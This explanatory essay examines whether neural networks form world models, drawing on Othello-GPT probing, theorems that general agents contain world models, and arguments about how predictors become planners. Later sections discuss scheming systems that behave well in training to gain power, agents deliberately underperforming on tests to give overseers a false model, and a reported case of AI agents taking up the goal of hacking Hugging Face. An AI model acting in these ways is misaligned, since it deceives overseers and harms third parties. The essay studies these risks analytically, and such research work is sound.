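# Why Emergent World Models Matter for AI Safety Arguments

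## What a world model is and how one is found inside a network

A world model is an internal representation of an environment from which one can work out the environment's states or how they change. In 1943, before artificial intelligence was a field, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. AI programs of the late 1960s used hand-built models of blocks on a table, but the approach failed to scale, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on such models altogether, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. Neural networks revived the idea because they can form their own approximations of an environment during training.

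A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next, and training adjusts the connections between layers to improve the outputs. Engineers choose the training task, but not what the activations in the middle layers represent. Researchers have found that some networks trained only to predict a sequence, or only to act, have activations that describe the situation behind their data. Many AI safety arguments rely on this finding, and how strongly it supports them depends on what "world model" means.

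### States and transitions

The term "world model" can refer to a state representation, which describes how things are now, or to a transition model, which predicts the state that will follow from a given state and action. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, imagine a robot vacuum cleaner whose network has a state representation that marks the robot's place on a simplified floor plan. If the network could also predict where the robot would be after turning left and moving forward a metre, it would have a transition model as well.

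In robotics and reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, "world model" usually means the transition model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), which proposes a common vocabulary for the field, centers the concept on predicting the next state from the current state and an action. This is written p(s′ | s, a), the probability of state s′ after action a in state s. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, the term more often means the state representation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg base their definition on the state representation and leave the effects of actions to later work.

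In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains a scale, proposed by the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, that ranks models by the questions they can answer. A look-up table only returns stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows their later positions. Predicting how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity.

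Safety arguments often need a world model towards the simulator end. For example, one worry is that an AI system might behave well only because it expects its developers to retrain it otherwise. Such a system would have to represent what the developers will do if it misbehaves and what they will do if it does not, and then compare the two. Even an accurate record of the present situation contains neither of those futures. Predicting what usually comes next is not enough either. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a predictor that does not take the action as an input averages over whatever actions occur in its data, which limits its use for planning. Most interpretability findings, however, concern the present state, probably in part because it gives researchers a known answer to check against.

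### Why predicting a sequence can call for a model of its source

A language model learns by predicting the next item, or token, in a sequence. Its training loss is −log p(next token | previous tokens), which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The loss has no term for a world, but whatever produced the sequence limits which tokens can follow.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) uses a short story to show how keeping track of a situation can help a language model predict text. A room contains a chest, and the only thing in the chest is a key. The story continues, "You pick up the key." In the next sentence, the reader may unlock a door but cannot take an apple out of the chest, because the chest is now empty, though no sentence states this. A model that tracks the chest's contents can give the apple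 sentence a low probability, and the same tracking helps with other stories about containers.

A model could in principle get the same result by storing continuations. This works in small domains, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg remark that a look-up table could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly without containing anything one would want to call a model of the game. It stops working when there are far more possible sequences than the network could store. Training then favours whatever computation lowers the loss across many sequences at once. Tracking the source is one such computation, but a large stock of approximate rules may do nearly as well, so the argument gives a reason to look for a world model but doesn't guarantee finding one. Li, Nye and Andreas found rough entity tracking of this kind inside two language models, BART and T5. In a text-adventure domain, they could recover the complete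 state from T5's activations 53.8% of the time, while guessing that nothing had changed since the start was right 9.7% of the time. In a domain about pouring liquids between beakers, they could recover it only 14.3% of the time.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment on this question uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, which a list of past moves does not include, because a disc may have changed colour several times since it was placed.

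In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random. The model received each game as a string of square names such as E3, D3, C5, and learned to predict the next one. It received no rules, no picture of the board and no indication that C4 lies below B4. After training, its most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorization, the team trained another copy on a dataset without any games that opened with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

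The researchers used probes to find out whether the network represented the board. A probe is a small classifier, trained separately after the network, that predicts a property from the network's activations. The researchers ran Othello-GPT on many partial games, recorded the 512 activations that each of its eight layers produced at the latest move, and used an ordinary program to compute the true board. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations alone, and tested them on examples held back from the probes' training. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear probe has an extra layer and can compute more complicated functions.

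| Squares misread, at the best layer | Untrained network | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network serves as a control, because even random layers preserve some information about the moves. The nonlinear probe does hardly better than the linear one on the untrained network but much better on the trained one, so training must have put something useful into the activations.

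In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell objects that a nonlinear probe is powerful enough to do some of the computation itself. If the activations were only a compressed copy of the move list, a strong enough probe might learn to replay the game and work out the board, even if the network had not. The control weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because a trained network might compress the moves into a form that is easier for a probe to use than a random network's. Mitchell changed her mind about the evidence when Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got linear probes to work by labelling discs "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

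The original experiment had another answer to the objection, an intervention. Here the researchers change the activations and test whether the network's behaviour changes as they predicted. Suppose that partway through a game the probe reads square E6 as white. The researchers want activations from which the same probe would read it as black. They hold the probe fixed and adjust the activations x by gradient descent, the method of small downhill steps that also trains networks:

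x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the board the probe reads, B′ is the board the researchers want, L measures the mismatch between them, and α sets the size of the step. They replace x with x′ and run the remaining layers. Editing one layer is not enough, because the next layer also uses activations from earlier moves. Those activations still reflect the old board, so the layer partly restores the original colour. The researchers therefore repeat the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last.

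Turning E6 black changes which moves are legal. If Othello-GPT relies on this representation, its predictions should shift to the moves that are legal on the edited board, even though the list of moves it received has not changed. The researchers took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. On 1,000 positions that can arise in play, the unedited network averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited boards, and the intervention reduced this to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

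The unreachable boards are stronger evidence because no training game passed through them, so the network had no stored continuation to use. Its later layers must compute legal moves from something that functions as a board.

This is good evidence for a state representation but much weaker evidence for a transition model. Othello-GPT updates its board after each move on the list, so something inside it has the same effect as the colour-changing rule for moves already made. The experiment did not test whether it ever computes the board that would result from a move not yet made. Training did not reward that computation either, because the games were random, winning did not matter, and the current board is enough to tell which moves are legal.

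### Decodable information and used information

If a probe reads some property off a network's activations with high accuracy, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give a simple example in which one part of the activations holds a perfect world model and all later layers read only the other part. A probe on the first part would succeed, but we would learn nothing from its success about how the network produces its output. A probe can also succeed by accident, because activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and some weighted sum of them may well match a simple feature of the world.

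Their definition makes the requirements explicit. The world W gives rise to the data X through an observation function α. The network's early layers f₁ turn the data into activations Z, and its later layers f₂ turn Z into the output Y. The activations contain a world model M if there are simple functions φ, from W to M, and g, from Z to M, such that

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

for every state w of the world, at least to a good approximation. In Othello-GPT, w is a game in progress, α(w) is its list of moves, φ(w) is the board and g is the probe. The word "simple" carries much of the load here, because an arbitrarily complicated g could extract almost anything.

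Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions that exclude trivial cases. The model counts as learned only if an equally simple function could not have read M straight from the input. It counts as emergent only if M is not already plain in the output, as it would be in a network whose task was to draw the board. It counts as causal if M predicts how some aspect of the output varies. Their example of the last condition is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive reviews when they fixed it at one. The network therefore uses the neuron, but the neuron explains only part of what the network does because it does not determine the next character.

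This distinction matters for safety. If a probe could detect from an AI system's activations whether the system was being tested, that alone would not show that the system behaves differently in tests. Researchers would have to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changed too.

### Implicit and explicit world models

Othello-GPT's board is an implicit world model, one encoded somewhere in a network that has another purpose. An explicit world model is a separate component that engineers build to predict the environment. They may write it by hand, as with the game rules built into the chess program AlphaZero, or train a network to do this. An agent with an explicit model can use it to predict the results of different sequences of actions, then carry out the most promising one. Researchers don't have to search for an explicit model, since its designers put it there. Many agents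 have only a policy, the rule (usually a trained network) by which an agent chooses its actions, so any world model they have is implicit. For instance, Erik Wijmans and colleagues reported in 2023 that navigation agents trained without an explicit model had formed something like maps in their memory.

An explicit world model does not necessarily contain a state representation as defined above. A network that predicts video frames is a world model because of the task it performs, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that it may not be possible to read a simple description of the scene from its activations.

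Language models are the difficult case. Zhu observes that text often describes actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the next token may teach a network to predict outcomes as well as imitate choices. He adds that a network that writes plausible continuations may still predict poorly when actions are unfamiliar or the predictions cover long periods.

### From the findings to the inferences

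Researchers have reported similar results outside Othello. Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues reported in 2021 that a language model trained on chess transcripts appeared to track the board. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that language models hold linear representations of places and dates, although Li, Viégas and Wattenberg caution that simple word statistics may already contain much of this information. Critics reply that such networks may hold many separate rules instead of one model. Mitchell cites a student team that found Othello-GPT neurons tied to particular patterns on a few squares, and tests of coherence also give some reason to suspect that the critics are right.

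From results like these, people draw conclusions of several kinds:

- A network that represents its environment may also be choosing actions by their expected results, and so may be planning.
- Since AI systems are part of the world that their training data describe, a good enough model of that world may come to include the system itself, along with the fact that it is in training or under test.
- If a probe can read a board, then perhaps a better one could read what an AI system takes to be true, even when its answers are false.
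- Networks that model their domain should cope with new situations better than networks that memorize, which would be a reason to expect more from future systems.
- An agent whose picture of the world is wrong or patchy can cause an accident without having any harmful goal.

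## Why an agent that can reach many goals must have a model of its world

The Othello researchers found a state representation by looking inside one network. Another line of argument starts from what an AI system can do and needs no access to its activations. An agent that can reach many different goals must take some account of how the world responds to its actions, so an observer who sees enough of its choices should be able to infer those responses. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) formalises this argument as a theorem. The theorem goes against Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without an internal one.

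### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, before this idea had been proved, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, the study of control systems, published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". People often cite the paper as proof that anything able to control a system contains a model of it, but Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. As Richens and colleagues reconstruct the result, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must, under several strong assumptions, have a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby treat this policy as the model because it pairs states with actions. But a policy that takes the same action in every state is also deterministic, and nobody could learn anything about the environment from it.

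*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also notes complaints that the theorem defines "model" and "goodness" too loosely, and Li and colleagues, whose definition of a world model appeared above, think its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) offers a cleaner theorem with a weaker conclusion, that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer doesn't have to interpret it this way, and the environment in the interpretation may differ from the real one.

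Decision theory has a similar problem. Leonard Savage and others proved that an agent whose choices obey certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it had beliefs and maximized expected utility. Richens and colleagues object that such beliefs may fit even an agent that acts at random. They wanted a result about the real environment that starts from competence, which is measurable, instead of rationality.

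### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment in their theorem is a controlled Markov process. It has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), or P for short, which depend only on the current state and action and do not change over time. The agent sees the full state. The environment must also be "communicating", meaning the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

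The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a particular action, either now, at the next step or eventually. An agent may have to complete several of these sub-goals in order, and the number in the sequence is the goal's depth, n. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either fix a machine, which takes many steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. Which option is better depends on how likely each repair step is to work.

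The agent is a policy that receives a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its failure rate δ compares it with the best possible policy:

P(agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best policy reaches the goal)

This must hold for every goal of depth up to n. If the best policy would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 has to succeed at least 54% of the time. The theorem makes no assumption about the agent's training or architecture. For any such agent with n greater than 1, the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

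|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

These estimates together make up a transition model, not merely a state representation.

### How either-or choices reveal a probability

Suppose we want to know how often pulling a lever in a certain room opens a trapdoor to the room below. We give the agent a goal that requires it to return to the room and pull the lever ten times. If its first action is a, it succeeds if the trapdoor opens at most k times, and if its first action is b, it succeeds if the trapdoor opens more than k times. The agent can't influence how often the trapdoor opens, so the best it can do is choose the likelier outcome, and its first action shows us which one it chose.

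Suppose the trapdoor opens on 30% of pulls and the agent pulls 10 times. When k is 2, "more than 2" has a 62% chance and "at most 2" has 38%, so a perfect agent begins with b. When k is 3, "at most 3" has a 65% chance, so the agent begins with a. The switch comes at 3, and 3 out of 10 is 0.3, the true probability. In general, the switch comes at the median of the binomial distribution, which is within one of the average number of openings, so more pulls give a finer estimate.

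An imperfect agent may take the worse bet only when the two are close. With δ = 0.1, the worse bet's chance of winning must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), about 47%, for the agent to take it. Neither 38% nor 35% is enough, so this agent also has to switch at 3. With more pulls, there are more near-ties around the switching point, but they make up a smaller share of the range.

Each pull uses two sub-goals, one for returning and pulling the lever and one for the outcome. The first action adds one more, so a depth of 51 corresponds to 25 pulls.

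The proof requires competence only at a small family of these bets, not at every goal of depth n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) reduces the requirement further by letting the agent choose between a run of r successes, with probability Pʳ, and a run of m failures, with probability (1 − P)ᵐ. Each goal then has only two alternatives, and the error still shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

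### What the error bound requires

The table applies the formula to an agent with δ = 0.1.

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 501 | 0.007 |

For an event with an even chance, an agent that is competent at depth 51 must have learned the probability to within about 0.1, and one that is competent at depth 501 to within about 0.03. The third row is more worrying because the allowed error of 0.021 is twice the true probability, so an agent can meet the standard while acting as if a one-in-a-hundred event never happened. The agent would have to be competent at a depth of about 22,000 before the formula guaranteed an error of no more than a tenth of that probability. Many safety-relevant events are rare, and the theorem gives little reason to expect that a generally capable agent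 has learned about them.

Greater goal depth can make up for a high failure rate. With δ = 0.9, an agent need only succeed a tenth as often as the best policy, yet at depth 501 its model must still estimate a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. Richens and colleagues conclude that for any δ below 1, the model becomes arbitrarily accurate as n grows. The result is mathematically correct, but a given agent may not meet its premise at large n. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that any suboptimal deterministic policy that uses only the current state and the goal will exceed any fixed failure rate at some depth. For such agents the premise holds only up to a limited n, and the guaranteed accuracy stops improving there.

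### Agents with only immediate goals

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that an agent that cares only about the very next state need not have a world model, even if it acts perfectly. They consider an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good whatever the transition probabilities are, so the agent's choices are compatible with any transition probabilities from 0 to 1. Where actions do differ, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to achieve its immediate goal, and a ranking of actions doesn't determine how likely each one is to succeed.

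The agent's policy must encode the probabilities because the agent has to compare long courses of action. We therefore can't apply the first theorem to a system just because it seems competent at one-step tasks, even many of them.

### A test on agents that break the assumptions

The researchers tested extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, ten agents for each length, and then queried each agent with a simpler version of the bets described above.

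Every agent broke the theorem's assumptions, because it failed completely on some goals however long its training walk. This made δ equal to 1, so the formula guaranteed nothing. The extracted models were still fairly good. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 when the queries went to depth 10 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, it stayed near 0.155 even at depth 600, presumably because they had seen too little of the environment. The average error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the goal depth the agents could handle with a low average failure rate. The theorem predicts the same pattern for the worst-case error.

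This is encouraging, but the test used model-based agents, which each built an explicit transition model from a random walk and planned with it. The experiment shows that the queries can recover a model the researchers knew was there, in a world small enough to check, but not that the method works on a large network trained without an explicit model, which is the case that matters most for the argument.

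### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem assumes a deterministic agent that sees everything. Cifuentes removed both assumptions, at a price.

If the agent may randomize, δ must be below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two bets succeeds half the time, which is always at least half as good as the better bet. At δ = 0.5 it therefore meets the standard, and we learn nothing from its choices. Below 0.5, the agent must favour the better bet whenever the gap between the two bets is wide enough, so extraction works, but less precisely. For an even chance, δ = 0.1 and 25 trials, the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for a deterministic agent.

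The theorem also extends to hidden states, even in an environment where every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains why this is less striking than it sounds. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually return to the room and pull the lever as often as necessary. The only difficulty is choosing the right bet with the first action. And because the goals refer to the true states, the agent can reach one without ever knowing that it has done so. If the goals are phrased in terms of what the agent observes, the conclusion fails, because an agent that always observes the same thing can do as well as possible without any knowledge of the world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also overturn the result. So the theorem covers hidden parts of the world only for an agent already assumed to be competent at goals about them.

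### Agents that cope with a changed environment

A year before the theorem on goals, Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a related result about agents that keep one objective while the environment changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment in the new ward. To make good decisions there, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

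Formally, the environment is a network of variables linked by cause and effect. A change is an intervention that resets or shifts a variable, and the agent learns which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all such tasks, the optimal decisions under every mixture of these changes determine the whole causal structure behind the agent's score, including variables that it never observes. Like the either-or bets, their method mixes two changes in varying proportions to find the proportion at which the best decision flips. An agent's regret is the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best possible. When regret is small, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to work out low-regret decisions.

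The assumptions are again demanding. The agent must be robust to interventions on every variable, and its decision must not affect the environment, which is true of tasks like classifying an image or making a diagnosis. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to agents whose decisions do affect the environment, and they expect agents robust to fewer interventions to have partial causal knowledge.

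Coping with changed environments takes more knowledge than reaching many goals in a fixed one. For example, an environment's state might include the air pressure and the reading on a barometer. A transition model gives the probability of each combination at the next step, which is enough to plan for any goal in that environment. An agent can have this model without knowing whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure, but it could then make mistakes if somebody jams the needle.

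### Extracting the model to make agents safer

Several proposals for AI safety need an accurate model of the environment, for instance to check an agent's plans before it carries them out. But agents may become competent in domains that people cannot model. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agent itself. Their algorithm needs only the agent's answers, so it would work even when a company keeps the network's weights private. The guaranteed accuracy of the extracted model rises with the agent's competence.

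The number of queries required is a serious obstacle. The test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and each needs its own series of queries. An environment described by just 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion states and more than 10¹⁸ pairs of them. Another obstacle is that the queries must describe goals in terms of states that both the person and the agent recognise, which is difficult when the agent's concepts differ from ours.

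More seriously, we cannot easily check the premise. The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible policy, and calculating what that policy would achieve requires the true transition probabilities, which we hoped to extract from the agent. The theorem also assumes that the agent tries to reach each goal it receives. If an agent deliberately took the worse bet when we tested it, we would extract a false model, and we could not tell from its answers alone.

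Lu and colleagues address part of this problem by testing one transition at a time. Their procedure certifies a transition only if the agent's answers agree with a known probability, such as one from a simulator or logged data. Their guarantee is much tighter when δ is small. In one test at n = 100, the bound was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the formula of Richens and colleagues. But part of their bound depends only on δ and does not shrink with depth, so for δ = 0.1 and a transition probability of 0.5, it never falls below about 0.031. In a maze with 625 states, they put a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when asked to write on the paper. They also prove that behaviour alone is not enough, because if an agent does badly in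 the real environment, one can construct a wrong model of it in which the same behaviour looks competent.

Extraction therefore seems more promising for auditing a few critical steps when a trusted simulator exists than for learning things people do not already know.

### What the theorems leave open

The algorithm estimates the true dynamics of the environment, not the agent's beliefs about them. An agent with an excellent model may plan badly, and its choices will then reveal less than it knows. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that assumes the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model. The same queries then return that model, including its mistakes. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it cannot be evidence that one exists.

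The theorems also do not show that the agent plans. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the premise, and we could extract a transition model from it, but looking up an entry involves no planning. A real network could not store such a table, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, but the proof does not establish how the network chooses its actions.

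The theorem assumes a communicating environment, which rules out irreversible events. The lever argument works because the agent can always return and try again, so it fails if the trapdoor can kill the agent or destroy the lever. Much of what people fear from AI systems is irreversible, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a capable agent models those events accurately.

Finally, general competence implies a world model, but a world model alone does not imply general competence. An orrery contains a model of the solar system but has no goals. Othello-GPT represents the board, but this gives no reason to think that it has the goal of winning. Richens and Everitt's converse result concerns what one could work out from a causal model, given an objective and a process that searches for good decisions. A world model by itself supplies neither, so finding one inside a language model does not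 show that the language model is an agent.

An agent with a bad enough model cannot be generally competent. Suppose we query a deterministic agent in an environment that meets the assumptions, and from its answers we estimate a probability of 0.7 for an outcome whose true probability is 0.5. The error is 0.2, but the largest error permitted at depth 51 and δ = 0.1 is 0.105. The agent must therefore fall short of the δ = 0.1 standard on at least one goal of depth 51 or less.

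## What must be added to a world model to make a planner

Richens and colleagues infer from an agent's competence that it has a world model. A common safety argument goes in the opposite direction. On this argument, a network with a rich enough model of its environment can acquire goal-directed planning with little further effort, so a system that only predicts may need little change to become one that pursues goals. The forum post *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* concludes that improving predictive tools also makes them more useful to whatever goal-maximizing systems come later.

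### One model, two goals

A planner needs three parts besides a transition model. One proposes actions, another scores the outcomes the model predicts, and a loop repeats the prediction and scoring for each proposed action and picks the action with the best score.

Suppose a computer controls the gate of a small dam above a village. Two units of water flow into the reservoir each day. A closed gate keeps all the water in, and an open gate lets all of it out, including that day's two units. If the reservoir holds s units in the morning, the transition model is:

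- gate closed: s′ = s + 2, and the village receives 0 units
- gate open: s′ = 0, and the village receives s + 2 units

The reservoir starts empty and the computer plans three days ahead, so there are eight possible plans. The loop runs each plan through the model, and we can score the results for two different goals. The "gentle" score equals minus the largest daily release minus the water left at the end, so it favours emptying the reservoir without a surge. The "flood" score is the largest daily release.

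| Gate on days 1, 2 and 3 | Daily releases | Water left | Gentle score | Flood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open, open, open | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | **−2** | 2 |
| open, open, closed | 2, 2, 0 | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| open, closed, open | 2, 0, 4 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| open, closed, closed | 2, 0, 0 | 4 | −6 | 2 |
| closed, open, open | 0, 4, 2 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| closed, open, closed | 0, 4, 0 | 2 | −6 | 4 |
| closed, closed, open | 0, 0, 6 | 0 | −6 | **6** |
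| closed, closed, closed | 0, 0, 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 |

With the gentle score, the computer opens the gate every day, but with the flood score it keeps the gate shut for two days and then releases six units at once. The model, the proposals and the loop are the same in both cases, and only the line that computes the score differs. The flood plan also requires looking ahead, because a computer that planned only one day at a time would open the gate on the first day to release two units.

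*Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the same separation formally. It defines the world model as a starting distribution over states and a transition rule, and it defines the goal separately. Its example is a drone that can deliver either a pizza or a bomb.

The missing parts take little code, and little work compared with building the model, but the resulting planner may be poor. If the planner chooses between two actions each day, there are over a billion possible thirty-day plans, so the part that proposes actions must be selective. Errors also accumulate. A model that predicts each day correctly 95% of the time, independently, gets a three-day forecast entirely right 86% of the time and a thirty-day forecast 21% of the time. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls predictive models and planning the "Achilles' heel" of AI agents, mainly because other agents react to what a planner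 does. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) evaluates agents that consult a world model before acting, and finds that even reliable predictions may not change what the agent does next.

### When training favours search

In the dam example, a programmer wrote the search, but training might also produce a search that nobody wrote. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. The learning algorithm that adjusts a network's weights is an optimizer. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer.

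This definition concerns what happens inside a system, not what the system achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. The distinction matters because a mesa-optimizer has an objective that no programmer specified. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It would behave the same in training whether it had learned to seek doors or red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that seeks red things might skilfully go to the wrong place.

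In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Hubinger made a similar point about search. A network that searches and a network with a large stock of rules can behave identically in training, so the training score does not determine which one we get. That depends on the inductive biases of training, its tendency to produce some networks rather than others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons to expect these biases to favour search.

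The first concerns diverse environments. Let P be the total effort that training puts into selecting a good network, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose there are N kinds of situation and each needs a completely different policy. Training can tune the network for each situation separately, or it can build a network that does x bits of searching for itself whenever it runs. If building that network costs f(x) bits, the total effort that goes into each situation is

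(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training has to divide its tuning among all N situations, but the network can apply its whole search to whichever one it is in. Suppose training has P = 10,000 bits of optimization available, and building a search that supplies x bits in each situation uses f(x) = x² of them. The rest go to tuning. With 2 situations, the best x is 1, and tuning supplies about 5,000 bits for each situation. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, and tuning supplies 75 bits for each. With 200, the best x is 100, and training uses all its bits to build the search.

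Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. It relies heavily on one of them, that every situation needs its own policy. Real situations have a lot in common, and rules learned in one often help in another, so the effective N is much smaller than the number of situations.

The second reason is compression. The list of turns that solves a maze gets longer as the maze grows, but a program that finds a path through any maze stays the same length. If training favours short descriptions, it may produce the path-finding program even when the training data contain only one maze.

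Search also takes more computation than following a stored rule. In the dam example, checking all eight plans takes 24 runs of the transition model, while a stored rule to open the gate takes none. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to work against mesa-optimizers. They also point out that gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so a search procedure has to be reachable through intermediate versions that each perform well, and a partly formed search procedure may be useless. A world model could shorten this path. A network that has learned to predict consequences for the sake of prediction already has the largest part of a planner, and training only has to add a way to use it.

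In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith tries to estimate this kind of extra computation for a "schemer", a system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer has to reason from its real goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training. Carlsmith imagines a network that can perform up to 10,000 computational steps in sequence and supposes that this reasoning takes ten of them, or 0.1%. A schemer may also have a simpler goal, but he estimates that this saves at most 0.0001% of the network's parameters. He concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the saving, though both could easily be lost in the noise of training. His calculation concerns schemers, not search in general, but it suggests that an argument from simplicity alone is weak, because a small saving in description length may not make up for extra computation on every run.

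### Three ways to get the missing parts

**Reinforcement learning on tasks.** Suppose a language model that already predicts consequences fairly well is trained on thousands of tasks, with a reward for each one it completes. Any change to its weights that makes its actions depend on those predictions will tend to raise the reward, so training reinforces the change. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that the best chess and Go programs used a hand-written search, and thought that a network that learned to play chess well without one would plausibly have to develop something like it internally. But reward can also build habits. A network that always faced the same three days at the dam would only need to learn to open the gate.

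**A short outer program** can make a planner out of a predictor without changing the predictor's weights. The program asks the predictor what would happen after each of several actions, scores the answers, carries out the best action and repeats. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) relies on this separation between the predictor and the system that acts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a predictor without goals, grants that somebody could modify it into an agent. The goal of such a system is easier to inspect because it is in the program or in a written instruction. The goal can also come from another AI agent rather than a person. According to *Math for AI safety*, this happened in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face.

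Carlsmith expects people to add the missing parts on purpose. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he considers whether planning might emerge unintentionally as systems become more sophisticated, but gives more weight to the usefulness of planners. He writes that he would find it a substantial comfort if planners turned out not to be useful.

**Imitation.** Much of a language model's training text records people pursuing goals. A model trained on the logs of a careful dam operator would learn to predict "open" each day, and one trained on a saboteur's logs would learn to predict "closed, closed, open". A model trained on both would have to infer from the text so far which operator's log it was continuing, and predict that operator's next entry.

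Some researchers therefore describe a language model as a simulator and the characters in its output as simulacra, as *A Case for LLMs as Self-Predictors* recounts. On this view, the network is more like a law of physics than an agent. The same physical laws govern a rock and a chess player, and they do not favour the player's victory. Similarly, a good predictor can continue the text of an agent with any goal, including one that pursues its goal badly. *Using Predictors in Corrigible Systems* argues that goal-seeking in a predictor's output does not imply that the model itself has goals.

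This distinction may not protect the village, because if an outer program carries out whatever the simulated saboteur does next, the flood happens whether or not the network has a goal. *Instrumentality Makes Agents Agenty* adds that prompting or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can restrict a predictor to outputs that pursue longer-term goals. A character that was only one possibility can then become the system's usual behaviour.

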